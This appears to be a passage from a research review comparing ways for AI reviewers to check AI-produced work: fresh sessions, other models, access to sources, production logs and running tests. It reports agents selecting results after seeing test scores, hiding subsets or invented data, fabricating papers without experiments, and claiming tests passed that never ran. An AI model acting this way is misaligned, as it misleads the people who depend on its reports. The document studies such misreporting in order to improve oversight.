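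Keeping the workers apart does not ensure that they make different mistakes. A classic way to make software reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. This assumes that the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in a well-known experiment. Although the programmers worked separately, they were all working on the same problem, and their versions failed in correlated ways, as Sion and April recount.

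Two sessions of one model have even more in common, because they run on the same weights. If a fresh session gave the model a different perspective, the model should find different errors there. Song tested this by taking all the errors found by either of two reviews and calculating the share found by both. This overlap was 52.2% for two artifact-only reviews and 59.9% for an artifact-only review and a same-session review, so leaving the conversation did not noticeably change which errors the model found.

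Agreement among many fresh sessions can be wrong too. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 separately attempt each of several hundred banking, law and consulting tasks ten times. All ten attempts agreed on 917 points, counting a shared omission as agreement. The agreed answer was wrong on 34% of those points.

### Using a different model

Some developers now offer a second model as the reviewer. GitHub's coding agent has an experimental feature, Rubber Duck, that uses a model from another family to assess the agent's plans and work. In Song's data, switching models changed what the reviewer found. The overlap with Claude's artifact-only reviews was 46.1% for GPT-5.4 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though some of that difference may only reflect how many errors each model found.

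The best choice of reviewer model depended on the material. On documents, every set-up with an outside model (F1 of 30.1% to 42.1%) beat every set-up with the producer's own model (17.4% to 24.5%). On code, the producer's model in a fresh session scored highest, at 40.7%. Outside models also made false complaints because of gaps or biases in their own training. By a rough keyword count, these made up 9.4% of their false complaints, and most claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist.

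Different models still share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. In up to 28% of its comparisons between systems, ignoring shared errors made one system look significantly better when an analysis that accounted for them found no significant difference.

Sion and April compared a fresh session of the same model with a different model in a study whose main hypotheses they registered beforehand. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small software services from written specifications and wrote tests for them. The services were correct, so the study measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests caught. The builder's tests caught 85.1% on average. Tests from a fresh session of the same model caught 95.4%, and tests from GPT-5.5 caught 85.1%.

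The faults that fresh sessions caught and the builder missed mostly involved subtle interactions that the builder had coded correctly but never thought to test. In one service, for example, a safeguard against charging a customer twice had to apply to the user, not only to the current login session. The builder got this right, but its tests would not have caught a later change that broke it. Fresh sessions also noticed gaps in that service's specification. In most runs they asked whether an empty payment key was valid, a question that the specification deliberately left open and the builder never raised.

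Sion and April conclude that a separate context strengthened the evidence more than a separate model did. But the study compares only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have done worse because it was less capable at this task. The fresh session also wrote its first tests from the specification before it saw the code, then had a chance to add tests for missed faults after reading the code. The builder had no matching extra round. The result supports using a fresh reviewer that knows the requirements, but it is little evidence for using one that doesn't know them.

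### Using separate evidence

Zhang and colleagues kept the model the same and varied what it could check. Their verifiers chose the best of ten attempts at each task in five collections of office and coding work. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as both producer and verifier, a judge that read and scored all ten attempts in one pass improved the average result by 0.1 points over a single attempt. Giving the judge the source files and tools raised the gain to 2.2 points. Adding separate sessions for disputed and agreed claims, along with written guidance on common errors, raised it to 4.4. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gains were 1.0, 2.0 and 4.1 points.

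Access to the files was not enough by itself. A more elaborate method that only compared the attempts with one another gained 2.3 points with Gemini, about as much as the judge with access. The verifier also had to check the right step. Even with the source files, it missed some errors that all ten attempts shared. In about 70% of these cases, it had checked a correct earlier step instead of the later one that contained the mistake.

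Song's own paper is a small example of what fresh sessions miss without outside evidence. Song had a fresh session review the draft, and it found 15 errors, including two serious inconsistencies between the abstract and the results. It did not question the references, but a later session that focused on them found that 7 of the 15 references had wrong or invented author names. The first published version still credited Tsui with figures showing that the blind spot grows with task difficulty. Those figures are not in Tsui's paper, which a reviewer could have discovered only by opening it.

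## The case for showing the reviewer the sources and requirements

The misattributed figures in Song's draft looked normal on the page but didn't match another document. People who want reviewers to see the sources and requirements argue that many serious errors are like this, and that even an excellent reviewer can't find them from the finished work alone.

### One output, two verdicts

The heat-pump report gives €310 million as the 2025 total, but the trade association's bulletin gave that figure as a forecast. A reviewer that sees only the report can't catch this error, because the report would read the same if the figure were correct. The reviewer also can't tell that "homes and offices" is wrong without knowing whether the client asked for both.

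Kumar and colleagues write a(y, w) for whether an output y is acceptable given w, everything the output had to respect, such as its sources and instructions. An informed reviewer sees both y and w, while a blind one sees only y. Suppose y is acceptable given w but unacceptable given some other material w′. A blind reviewer that always gives y the same verdict is then wrong in one of the two situations.

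Varying the verdict at random doesn't help. Suppose a reviewer rejects sentences like the one about €310 million with probability q. It then flags a share q of the wrong ones, but also a share q of the right ones. Its balanced accuracy on these sentences is:

(q + (1 − q)) ÷ 2 = 0.5

This is no better than chance, whatever the value of q. A more suspicious reviewer catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. A blind reviewer can beat 0.5 only if the wrong sentences look different from the right ones on the page.

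The answer about adding a second floor to a house comes from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that AI assistants wrote from retrieved passages, in which human annotators marked the errors. If the passages had included no cost information (w), declining to give a figure would have been right. But one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly rising to $400 or $500 (w′). For a second floor of 1,000 square feet, the main range comes to $100,000 to $300,000. The annotators marked the reply as contradicting its source.

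Even a reviewer who knew a lot about building costs would have needed to see the three passages to catch this error, because the assistant's claim was about what they contained.

Under this argument, the reviewer needs only the details of w that could change a verdict, and can do without others, such as the bulletin's page layout. Formally, a summary h(w) is adequate if any two situations with the same summary also have the same verdict for every possible output. An adequate summary may be much shorter than the source. In one of the study's tests, about a tenth of the source provided almost all the benefit.

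### Why more careful reading cannot fill the gap

Kumar and colleagues support the argument with a theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality. In a chain where the source W shapes the output Y, and the reviewer's report R depends only on Y, the theorem gives:

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; Y)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The report can't contain more information about the source than the output does. Similarly, sharpening a blurred photograph of a page can make faint letters easier to read, but it can't restore letters that left no mark on the photograph.

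The theorem applies only if the reviewer learns about the source through the output alone. A model that read the same source or something similar in training can also draw on what it learned then. How much this helps is an empirical question.

The other support comes from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves. Ashby distinguished regulators by where they get their information. A thermostat in a water bath can't react to a cold flask until the water has started to cool. Ashby called such a device error-controlled and showed that it can only be partly successful. It gets information about a disturbance only through the harm it is supposed to prevent, so the better it prevents the harm, the less information it gets. A device that could detect the flask before the water cooled could turn up the heat in advance.

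Kumar and colleagues class a judge that sees only the output as error-controlled. This gives the judge too much credit. A thermostat, which is error-controlled, can detect a drop in temperature, but a judge that sees only the second-floor answer has no sign that it is wrong.

Legal evidence raises a similar issue. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that an AI agent's log can support a finding of fact only if it records the relation the finding depends on, such as where information came from or who authorised an action. Janssen presents this condition as necessary but not sufficient. Giving a reviewer the sources is not sufficient either, since the reviewer can still misread them.

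### Debate experiments with a hidden article

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had already compared judges with and without a source, as part of a study of debate. Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge chooses between them. Testing this required a judge that knew less than the debaters, so the questions were about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debaters could quote the text using a tool that verified the quotations. A naive judge with neither the text nor a debate gave a lower baseline, and an expert judge with the text gave an upper one.

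Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also compared judges who answered with and without the article, and added tasks in which the debaters had no material hidden from the judge. Later work suggests that hiding the article affected the results. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate has helped in some settings and made no difference in others, especially those where nothing is hidden from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that verified quotes and private access to the text make it harder to tell what debate itself contributes. Some of the early benefit may have come from quotations that showed the judge parts of the missing article.

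### The blind and informed comparison

In October 2026, Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on several kinds of work, varying only whether it saw the material that a blind judge lacks. The judge reviewed each item both ways, using the same prompt and the same rubric of error types. They ran it three times per item in each condition and combined the results. The material shown to the blind judge varied by dataset.

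| Dataset | Work under review | Blind judge saw | Informed judge also saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Answers and summaries written from supplied material | The output | The supplied material |
| LLM-AggreFact | Single claims, from 11 smaller datasets | The claim | The source document |
| FRANK | News summaries | The summary | The article |
| HaluEval | Answers, dialogue replies and summaries | The output, with the question or dialogue history where there was one | The supporting knowledge |
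| WMT-MQM | Translations | The translation | The original sentence |
| IFEval | Responses to instructions with checkable constraints | The response and a list of constraint types | The instruction |

A seventh dataset, of arithmetic problems, was used only in experiments where a model revised its work using the judge's report. HaluEval's question-answering test, where the blind judge still sees the question, is closest to ordinary practice. IFEval's blind test is much stricter because the judge can't see the instruction, and so doesn't know what the task was.

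The main comparison used three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On RAGTruth, they read 250 answers with errors and 50 without, and quoted any text they thought was wrong. A program compared the quoted characters with those the annotators had marked. On LLM-AggreFact, the judges decided whether each of 1,100 claims was supported, and their decisions were checked against human labels.

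| Judge | RAGTruth F1, blind | RAGTruth F1, informed | LLM-AggreFact balanced accuracy, blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 | 0.575 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 | 0.565 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 | 0.587 |

When judges had the source document, their balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact rose to between 0.775 and 0.795. Half of the claims were sound, so these figures are also the share of correct verdicts. The worst judge with the document was right on 77.5% of claims, compared with about 59% for the best judge without it and 50% for random guessing. The document helped on all 11 of the smaller datasets.

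On RAGTruth, the strongest judge without the source scored lower (0.217) than the cheapest judge with it (0.336). The judges without the source scored low in large part because they flagged text indiscriminately. In answers with no errors, they marked 73% to 80% of the text as wrong. Judges with the source were also far from reliable, marking 25% to 57% of the text in those answers as wrong.

The problem is more severe with the news summaries. Gemini, judging without the article, flagged 93% of the sentences with errors but also 80% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.565. With the article, it flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and only 31% of the correct ones, and its balanced accuracy rose to 0.769. The improvement came entirely from flagging fewer correct sentences.

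This fits the argument about a single verdict, because a judge that can't tell right sentences from wrong ones must favour either approval or rejection. In the second-floor case the judge favoured approval and missed an error, and on the news summaries it favoured rejection. A builder who looked only at the share of errors found would conclude that the blind judge of news summaries was the better one.

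Showing the reviewer the requirements also helps. On IFEval, a judge given the actual instruction found 77.9% of the broken constraints, compared with 37.5% when it had only a list of possible constraint types. Song's tentative evidence for hiding the request did not specifically cover broken constraints, which are the only errors IFEval tests.

If blind judges miss errors because they lack evidence, supplying it should help most with errors that can't be detected from the output alone. Before scoring, Kumar and colleagues rated 49 categories of error by how much of the evidence lay outside the text. On average, the informed judge found 10 percentage points fewer errors than the blind one where all the evidence was in the text, but 21 points more where all of it was outside. Across the categories, the correlation between the rating and the informed judge's advantage was 0.65, though it fell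 to 0.58 without two sets of translations.

They also tried to strengthen the blind judge by adding a detector for contradictions within an answer. With the detector, the judge found 30% of the errors on RAGTruth, down from 65%, and raised 4.3 false alarms per error-free answer, down from 12.4. The marked errors contradicted the source, and an answer can contradict its source without contradicting itself.

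### How well the result holds up

In the study's larger RAGTruth test, the gain from showing the source depended on the scoring method. Gemini found 366 of 562 marked errors without the source and 514 with it, a gain in recall of 0.263. For these counts, Kumar and colleagues had a small language model decide whether each complaint identified a marked error. Under a stricter rule, which required Gemini's quotation to overlap with the marked text, the gain vanished, with Gemini finding 95% of the errors without the source and 92% with it.

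The stricter rule also has a flaw. Blind judges quote heavily, and a judge that quotes most of an answer will overlap with nearly every error in it, even if its complaint is about something else. In a basic check, Kumar and colleagues paired complaints with errors from unrelated answers, and the small model wrongly accepted only 3 of 300 pairs. But nobody read its decisions. The results in the table above are safer evidence, because they rely on the datasets' own labels or scoring program, and the F1 score penalises judges that quote too much.

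The source doesn't help everywhere. It raised balanced accuracy from 0.614 to 0.639 on HaluEval's dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. Both gains are small enough to be chance. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge could not use so much text. In translations from English, having the original sentence reduced the share of errors the judge found by 7 percentage points in German and 11 in Russian. They suggest, but did not test, that the original drew the judge's attention to meaning and away from other faults in a language it reads less well.

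Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions with numerical thresholds, counting each part of a compound prediction separately, and tested 81. Only 32 met their threshold. Fifty went in the predicted direction, and three came out clearly the opposite way. This is a poor record for the theory. Attempts to predict results for individual items from measures such as the variety of possible answers all failed or found nothing, but the predictions comparing blind and informed judges on RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact held up, apart from those based on such measures. The case for showing the reviewer the source therefore rests on the measured gaps and the simple argument about verdicts, and gets little extra support from cybernetics.

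Readers can't check when the predictions were made, since they were kept in a private repository with no outside timestamp. The large RAGTruth run with Gemini was finished before the first prediction, though a later run with Claude Haiku 4.5 met its threshold with a gain of 0.227. The authors all work at a company, Hosho, and provide the prompts and logs only on request. But all seven datasets are public, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

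### Can a stronger model do without the source?

One objection to showing the reviewer the sources is that a model might already know that a figure is wrong without opening the bulletin, and a better model will know more. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the model can learn facts from its training as well as from the work it reviews.

In the main comparison, using a more capable judge helped mainly when it could see the source. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet without the source, the three judges' balanced accuracies on LLM-AggreFact were within 0.022 of each other. On RAGTruth, moving from Gemini to Opus raised F1 by 0.024 without the source and by 0.140 with it. Showing the judges the user's question as well changed F1 by less than 0.02 in either direction.

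One result is more favourable to the objection. When the small language model did the matching, blind Opus found 79% of the RAGTruth errors, compared with 61% for blind Gemini and 92% for informed Gemini, so the stronger model closed more than half of the gap. It's hard to know how much of this gain came from knowledge and how much from lucky flagging. Kumar and colleagues caution that three judges with similar blind scores do not establish a ceiling, and stronger models than Opus 4.8 now exist.

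A separate experiment in the same study tested two models on 500 HaluEval questions, with and without the supporting knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, got 32% right without it and 93% with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 45% and 95%. Without the knowledge, the better model led by 13 percentage points, while adding the knowledge raised both models' scores by at least 50 points. The models were answering questions rather than reviewing answers, but a reviewer that checks an answer from memory faces much the same limits. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that judges struggle on questions they can't answer themselves. In its tests, a small judge given good reference answers written by people agreed better with human annotators than GPT-4o, a stronger judge, did when given model-written ones.

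Public technical standards should be a good case for a model's own knowledge. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested judges on RFCs, the numbered documents that define how the internet works. New RFCs often replace old ones, and a public index records each replacement. The judges had to notice when an answer cited an RFC that had already been replaced on the date in the question. As a control, they also saw the same answer with an earlier date in the question, when the citation was still correct. A judge's score was the percentage of outdated citations it caught for the right reason, minus the percentage of these correct citations it rejected as out of date or not yet published.

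A pilot used 24 cases in which a new document had replaced an old one. Some judges saw only the question and the answer with its citation. Others also saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without the sentences that announced the replacement.

| Judge | Citation only | With both documents' details |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 71 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12 | 67 |

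A judge's own knowledge clearly helps. Gemini correctly identified 11 of the 24 outdated citations from memory, and the larger models did better than Gemma, a smaller open-weight model. But Gemma with the documents beat Gemini without them. One replacement is worth about four points in these scores, so the smaller differences mean little, but the gap between the two columns is large for every judge.

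A model's own knowledge can also make it a worse judge. On HaluEval's question-answering test, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 0.790 when it did not see the question and 0.645 when it did. It flagged 20% of correct answers as wrong without the question and 54% with it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led Gemini to think of its own answer and reject anything different, though the two prompts also differed in wording. This result weakens one of their comparisons, in which adding the supporting knowledge raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.852, because hiding the question produced most of the same gain. Something in the wrong answers must have let Gemini recognize many of them without the question.

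A reviewer given the right material may still rely on what it already believes. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with reference answers that conflicted with the models' own knowledge and instructed them to grade against the reference. The judges often followed their own knowledge instead, and common prompting techniques helped only a little. The researchers created the conflicts by swapping in different answers, some of them implausible. But real sources also contain surprising claims, and a reviewer that corrects them from memory will misjudge work that reports them faithfully.

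A stronger model can most plausibly do without the source when the fact is public, stable and widely repeated, and the work only has to be true. For example, it could notice that a report gives the wrong year for a famous treaty. The model's own knowledge is much less useful when the source is recent or private, or when the work has to be faithful to a particular document whether or not that document is right. A reviewer can't learn from training that the heat-pump client asked for homes only. A reviewer with a search tool could find the association's bulletin, but that would make it an informed reviewer, and it still wouldn't have the brief.

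Giving a reviewer material makes its judgments depend on the accuracy of that material. In their main test, Shah and colleagues also showed the judges a line from a record of which documents were still in force. They had deleted half of the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed the cited document as current for 24 outdated citations. The judges still had the details of both documents, and with those details alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had caught 23 of the 24. With the record, Gemini caught 1 and GPT-5.5 caught 9. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 17 to 9, and Gemma from 13 to none. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms that the record had prevented.

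## The case for showing the reviewer how the work was done

Even with the bulletin and the brief, a reviewer of the heat-pump report would not learn that the researcher agent had found a lower sales total and dropped it. The third of the four views is therefore that the reviewer should also see the production record.

### Faults that leave no mark on the finished work

Suppose an agent tries 20 new versions of a forecasting method, none of them really better than the old one. If each has an independent 5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The agent writes up the lucky version and leaves out the other 19. A researcher who tried only that version and got the same result could write the same paper word for word, but the result would be much stronger evidence that the version is better. A reviewer couldn't tell the two papers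 apart by looking at the dataset or by rerunning the reported experiment on it, because the rerun would reproduce the number in both cases.

Other faults work the same way. An agent can leave out the runs that crashed, test its method on a convenient part of the data and describe the result as if it covered everything, or claim that all tests passed when it never ran them. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, which documents four attempts at automated research, lists declaring success despite obvious failures among six recurring problems. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* reports 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in simulated physics data. In eight of them, the agent reached a right-looking result through faulty reasoning that broke down when conditions changed.

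Reviewers who read only the paper can miss even complete fabrication. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversarial study, BadScientist, in which agents wrote papers without running any experiments. Automated reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some raised concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

An outsider without a record of how the work was done can look for indirect signs of selective reporting. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) uses AI agents to reanalyse published studies in other defensible ways. For one study, of the variants examined, only the published choice of sample gave a result significant at the 5% level. That is suspicious, but it doesn't prove selective reporting, because it doesn't show which analyses the original researchers tried.

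### How a log exposes selective reporting

Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. They fit a method on the training set, choose between versions on the validation set, and measure the chosen version once on the test set. If they choose by test score instead, the score they report is partly due to luck.

In the following invented log, an agent has run five versions of a new method. The best earlier method scores 72% on the test set.

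| Run | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | In the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 70% | No |
| 2 | 74% | 69% | No |
| 3 | Crashed | None | No |
| 4 | 66% | 75% | Yes |
| 5 | 72% | 71% | No |

The paper reports one experiment, with a test accuracy of 75%, and concludes that the new method beats the old one by three points. A reviewer with the log can check this in four steps:

1. List every run, including the crash, with its settings, data and scores.
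2. Find the run whose numbers appear in the paper, which is run 4.
3. Work out which run the validation scores would have selected. That is run 2, which scores three points below the old method on the test set.
4. Check whether the paper mentions the other runs and gives a reason for choosing run 4.

Running many experiments is normal, and a reviewer can also use the same list to clear an honest paper of suspicion. If the agent had reported run 2 and said that it was the best of five on validation, the reviewer could have confirmed this from the log.

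A paper can at least state how many attempts the system made and how it chose among them. Ding and colleagues propose a reporting checklist with this as the minimum, and found that 67% of their 24 research systems met it. A reviewer would still need the log to confirm the statement.

### Four faults in two research systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for faults of this kind in two open-source systems that carry out research and write it up, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task that could not have appeared in the underlying models' training data. Each item is a row of symbols, each with a shape and a colour, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is labelled "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to develop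 a method that learns from examples to classify the rows.

The first fault was choosing easy benchmarks (datasets researchers use to compare methods). Luo and colleagues listed 20 datasets of varying difficulty under random names and asked each system to choose four. When the list included the best previous scores, which were higher for easier datasets, The AI Scientist took 47.1% of its choices from the easiest tier, compared with 18.0% when the scores were left out. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list, whatever their order, in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice.

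The second was data leakage, where information from the test set gets into training. To detect it, the experimenters flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method without leakage should not score much above 80% or 70%. Neither system leaked test data into training, but some scores exceeded these limits because the system had used only part of the data or had made up its own. The AI Scientist did one or the other in 5 of 20 runs, with reported scores as high as 100%, and its papers did not always disclose it. Agent Laboratory did so in 2 of 20 runs and disclosed neither. In one of those runs, the reason recorded in its log was to speed up training or prototyping.

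To test for the third fault, misuse of metrics, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy, arranged to give conflicting results, and let them report either or both. The systems' choices were arbitrary, with no sign that either system picked the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, and usually reported both when the colour-based one came first. The AI Scientist used neither in 16 of 40 runs and substituted measures of its own.

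The clearest fault was post-hoc selection, choosing what to report after seeing the test results. The experimenters took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, all ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores and left the other scores unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidate. The AI Scientist chose the top candidate in 82% of 200 trials before the reversal and 31.5% after it. The bottom candidate, which now had the best test score, went from 0% to 49%. In Agent Laboratory, the top candidate fell from 78.5% to 43.5% and the bottom one rose from 1% to 10%.

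### An auditor with and without the record

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a model could detect these faults. For each fault they assembled 200 items, half with the fault and half without. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own output, so they planted these two faults in existing projects. For leakage, they edited the code to put test data in the training set and changed the logs to match. In the first condition, the auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received a description of the task, the finished paper and rules for detecting one fault. In the second, it also received the logs and code.

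| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False positives, paper alone | False positives, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 44% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

Overall, F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.75, and the improvement is statistically significant for every fault. With the paper alone, this auditor did about as well as guessing, which would give an accuracy of 50%.

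The false positives would matter more in practice than in this balanced sample. If only 10 of 100 papers had a given fault, an auditor with the record would, at the overall rates, flag about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 papers without the fault, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. For an auditor with the paper alone, about one flag in nine would be correct.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the logs from that of the code, because the auditor got both or neither. Luo and colleagues argue that logs reveal post-hoc selection, since they list the unreported results, and that code reveals leakage, since it contains the faulty split of the data. The results are compatible with this. The gain was largest for leakage, but the experimenters had also altered the logs of those projects, so it may not come from the code alone. For post-hoc selection, access to the logs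 and code raised the share of faults found from 32% to 67% and hardly changed the false positives.

The auditor also had an easier job than most reviewers. It was told which fault to look for, and for post-hoc selection its prompt listed the code and log of every attempted experiment, so the first of the four steps above was already done. However, the published prompt for post-hoc selection explains that fault and then ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage. If the auditor received that wording, its score on post-hoc selection is hard to interpret.

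In *The more you automate, the less you see*, a revised study published in a journal in October 2026, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) again conclude that evaluating the manuscript alone is not enough. Liu and colleagues give the study's accuracy as 53.7% from the manuscript and 81.5% with material from the research workflow. The 2025 version recommends that journals and conferences require logs and code with any paper that an AI system has produced.

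### What a coding agent's record can answer

In software, the record could answer questions that a reviewer would otherwise put to the author. An earlier study of 900 code-review discussions identified seven things that reviewers want to know, such as why the author made a change and whether another solution would suit better. Estes and colleagues add four that matter more when an agent wrote the code, and ask which of the eleven the agent's record can supply. Some of their answers are:

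| What the reviewer wants to know | What the record offers | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent and model made this, and from what prompt? | All three | Directly |
| Was it properly tested? | The checks run after the last edit, who wrote them, their results, and whether the agent changed a check between runs | Partly |
| Does the description match the work? | Logged events to compare with the agent's claims | Partly |
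| Would another solution be better? | Edits that the agent discarded or reversed | Partly |
| Was the change needed? | Whether the agent saw a failure before its first edit | Partly |
| Could it break something else? | Whether the agent looked for other code that uses what it changed | Partly |
| Does the review need a specialist? | Nothing relevant | No |

Even when the record contains the evidence, the reviewer still has to judge what it shows. A logged test, for example, can pass without exercising the change.

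The distinction between a claim and a logged event is the most useful part of the proposal. A reviewer can tell from the diff if an agent describes a change it never made, but if the agent writes that the tests pass, the diff doesn't show whether it ran them, which ones it ran, or whether it wrote them itself. Estes and colleagues would have a program extract these facts into a short summary that cites the logged step behind each item and labels anything that is only the agent's own explanation.

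The case for showing reviewers the record rests on what the record contains, and nobody has yet measured whether seeing the record improves reviews. Estes and colleagues plan to give people the diff alone, the raw record or the extracted summary, and count how often they approve incorrect changes. They will then repeat the test with model reviewers.

### Asking the producer for a better report

A cheaper option is to make the producer report more about what it did. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) tested this with ten small tasks in a program of about 600 lines. Some agents received an ordinary, well-written request, while others received a "delegation contract" that set out the goal, the files they could change and the evidence they had to return, including commands run, test results and known limitations. Two Claude models made 64 runs. Three model reviewers then scored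 each run from the request, the diff, the agent's report and the visible test results, without being told whether the agent had a contract.

The reviewers' average score for sufficiency of evidence rose from 3.90 to 4.73 out of 5, with increases in 22 of 30 matched pairs and decreases in none. Ambiguity also fell slightly. The share of reports that stated known limitations rose from 0% to 80%, and the share that listed the commands run rose from 7% to 70%. Agents described the remaining risks only when a template required it, and all four with that template did so. The contracts increased token use by 13% and running time by 38%.

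Every run passed the hidden tests with or without a contract, so the contracts made no difference to correctness and the reviewers had no faulty code to catch. The study shows that agents supply evidence when asked and that model reviewers then give higher marks for evidence, but it does not show that the reviewers make better decisions. Their rate of outright acceptance rose from 86% to 93%, which could be chance. The reviewers also came from the same model family as the agents, and a Claude-based assistant ran the study and drafted the paper.

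A report of this kind can reveal details of the process that the diff does not. One agent with a contract disclosed that the first version of its test had a mistake, which it fixed, and the reviewers gave it credit. But the producer writes the report, so it can be wrong. Another agent, working without a contract, wrote that four login tests had been failing when only two had, and two of its three reviewers noticed. An agent could also invent a test run and report it under the right heading, and only a log written by the surrounding software would show that the run never happened.

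### When the full record does not help

Estes and colleagues acknowledge that raw records are often too long to use during a review. Mistakes are also hard to locate in them. In the 95 failed runs, a model that read each log in full often disagreed with people about where the decisive mistake occurred.

The best evidence against simply giving the reviewer a record of how the work was done comes from Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. They collected coding agents' attempts to fix real issues in open-source projects and used each project's official tests, which the agents never saw, to decide which attempts were correct. Of 154 attempts by GPT-5.4, 101 were defective, and in 76 of those the agent had left out something the fix required. Six older or smaller models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, then reviewed the work using different kinds of material.

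Reviewers that saw only the issue and the patch (the proposed code change) accepted almost every patch. In a development set of 32 attempts, Llama accepted all nine patches that had omissions. Showing reviewers the full record did not solve this. None of the six reviewers achieved its best balance between catching defective patches and accepting correct ones with the full record, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model given that record caught only 17% of omissions.

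One case shows why. The agent had to fix an issue in Django, a framework for building websites, by making a database filter reject any value other than true or false. It added a check for those two values and wrote a test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the filter still accepted 1. In the record, the agent appears diligent, opening the right files and writing a plausible fix. But all its attempts to run the new test failed for technical reasons, and it finished anyway. Llama accepted the patch when given only the patch, but was uncertain when given the full record.

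Guo and colleagues also tried notes that a program had extracted from the record and organised. For the Django patch, the notes included the facts that the tests had never run and that the comparison with true and false might behave oddly, and Llama rejected the patch. But with notes like these, Llama also rejected about three quarters of the acceptable patches among the 154. On the development set, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of defective patches but also rejected 86% of acceptable ones. A correct patch to a PHP project had the same warning sign as the Django patch, because its agent couldn't run any tests without programs that were not installed. A reviewer who sees that no tests ran learns only that the patch is unchecked, which is also true of many patches that work.

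These results are compatible with those of Luo and colleagues, because the two studies looked for different faults. If an agent reports only its best run, the other runs are still in the log. But if it forgets that Python treats 1 as true, the log contains no step where it considered this. Luo's auditor also had a specific question to answer about the process, while Guo's reviewers had to decide whether a patch was acceptable overall. Stronger reviewers than these six might get more from a full record, and some might have spotted the Django mistake from the patch alone. Running the filter once with the value 1 would have exposed the mistake without a stronger reviewer or a full record.

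## The case for testing the work instead of reading it

The fourth view is that reading is a weak way to find errors, whatever the reviewer is given to read, and that a reviewer should produce new evidence by running code, recomputing a figure or checking a proof. This view is based on cases like the Django patch, where running the code once would have exposed the mistake.

A test result doesn't depend on how convincing the work looks. If a filter wrongly accepts the input 1, running it on 1 will show the bug however tidy the patch or confident the summary, but somebody has to think of trying 1.

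### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) studies coding agents that work with no outside checks. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request asks for a change the project's developers made. Language models wrote the specifications from the tests the developers had added, without seeing the developers' code. The agents never see those tests.

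For each request, the agent starts a new conversation with the specification and the code it had at the end of the previous request. It submits when it believes it has finished. A separate program then runs the hidden tests, but the agent doesn't learn the result, and the next request follows whether or not the code passed.

The ten agents completed 95% of individual requests, but only 51% of chains ended with code that passed every hidden test. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, the agents would complete all twenty requests in a chain 36% of the time (0.95^20). They did so 39% of the time.

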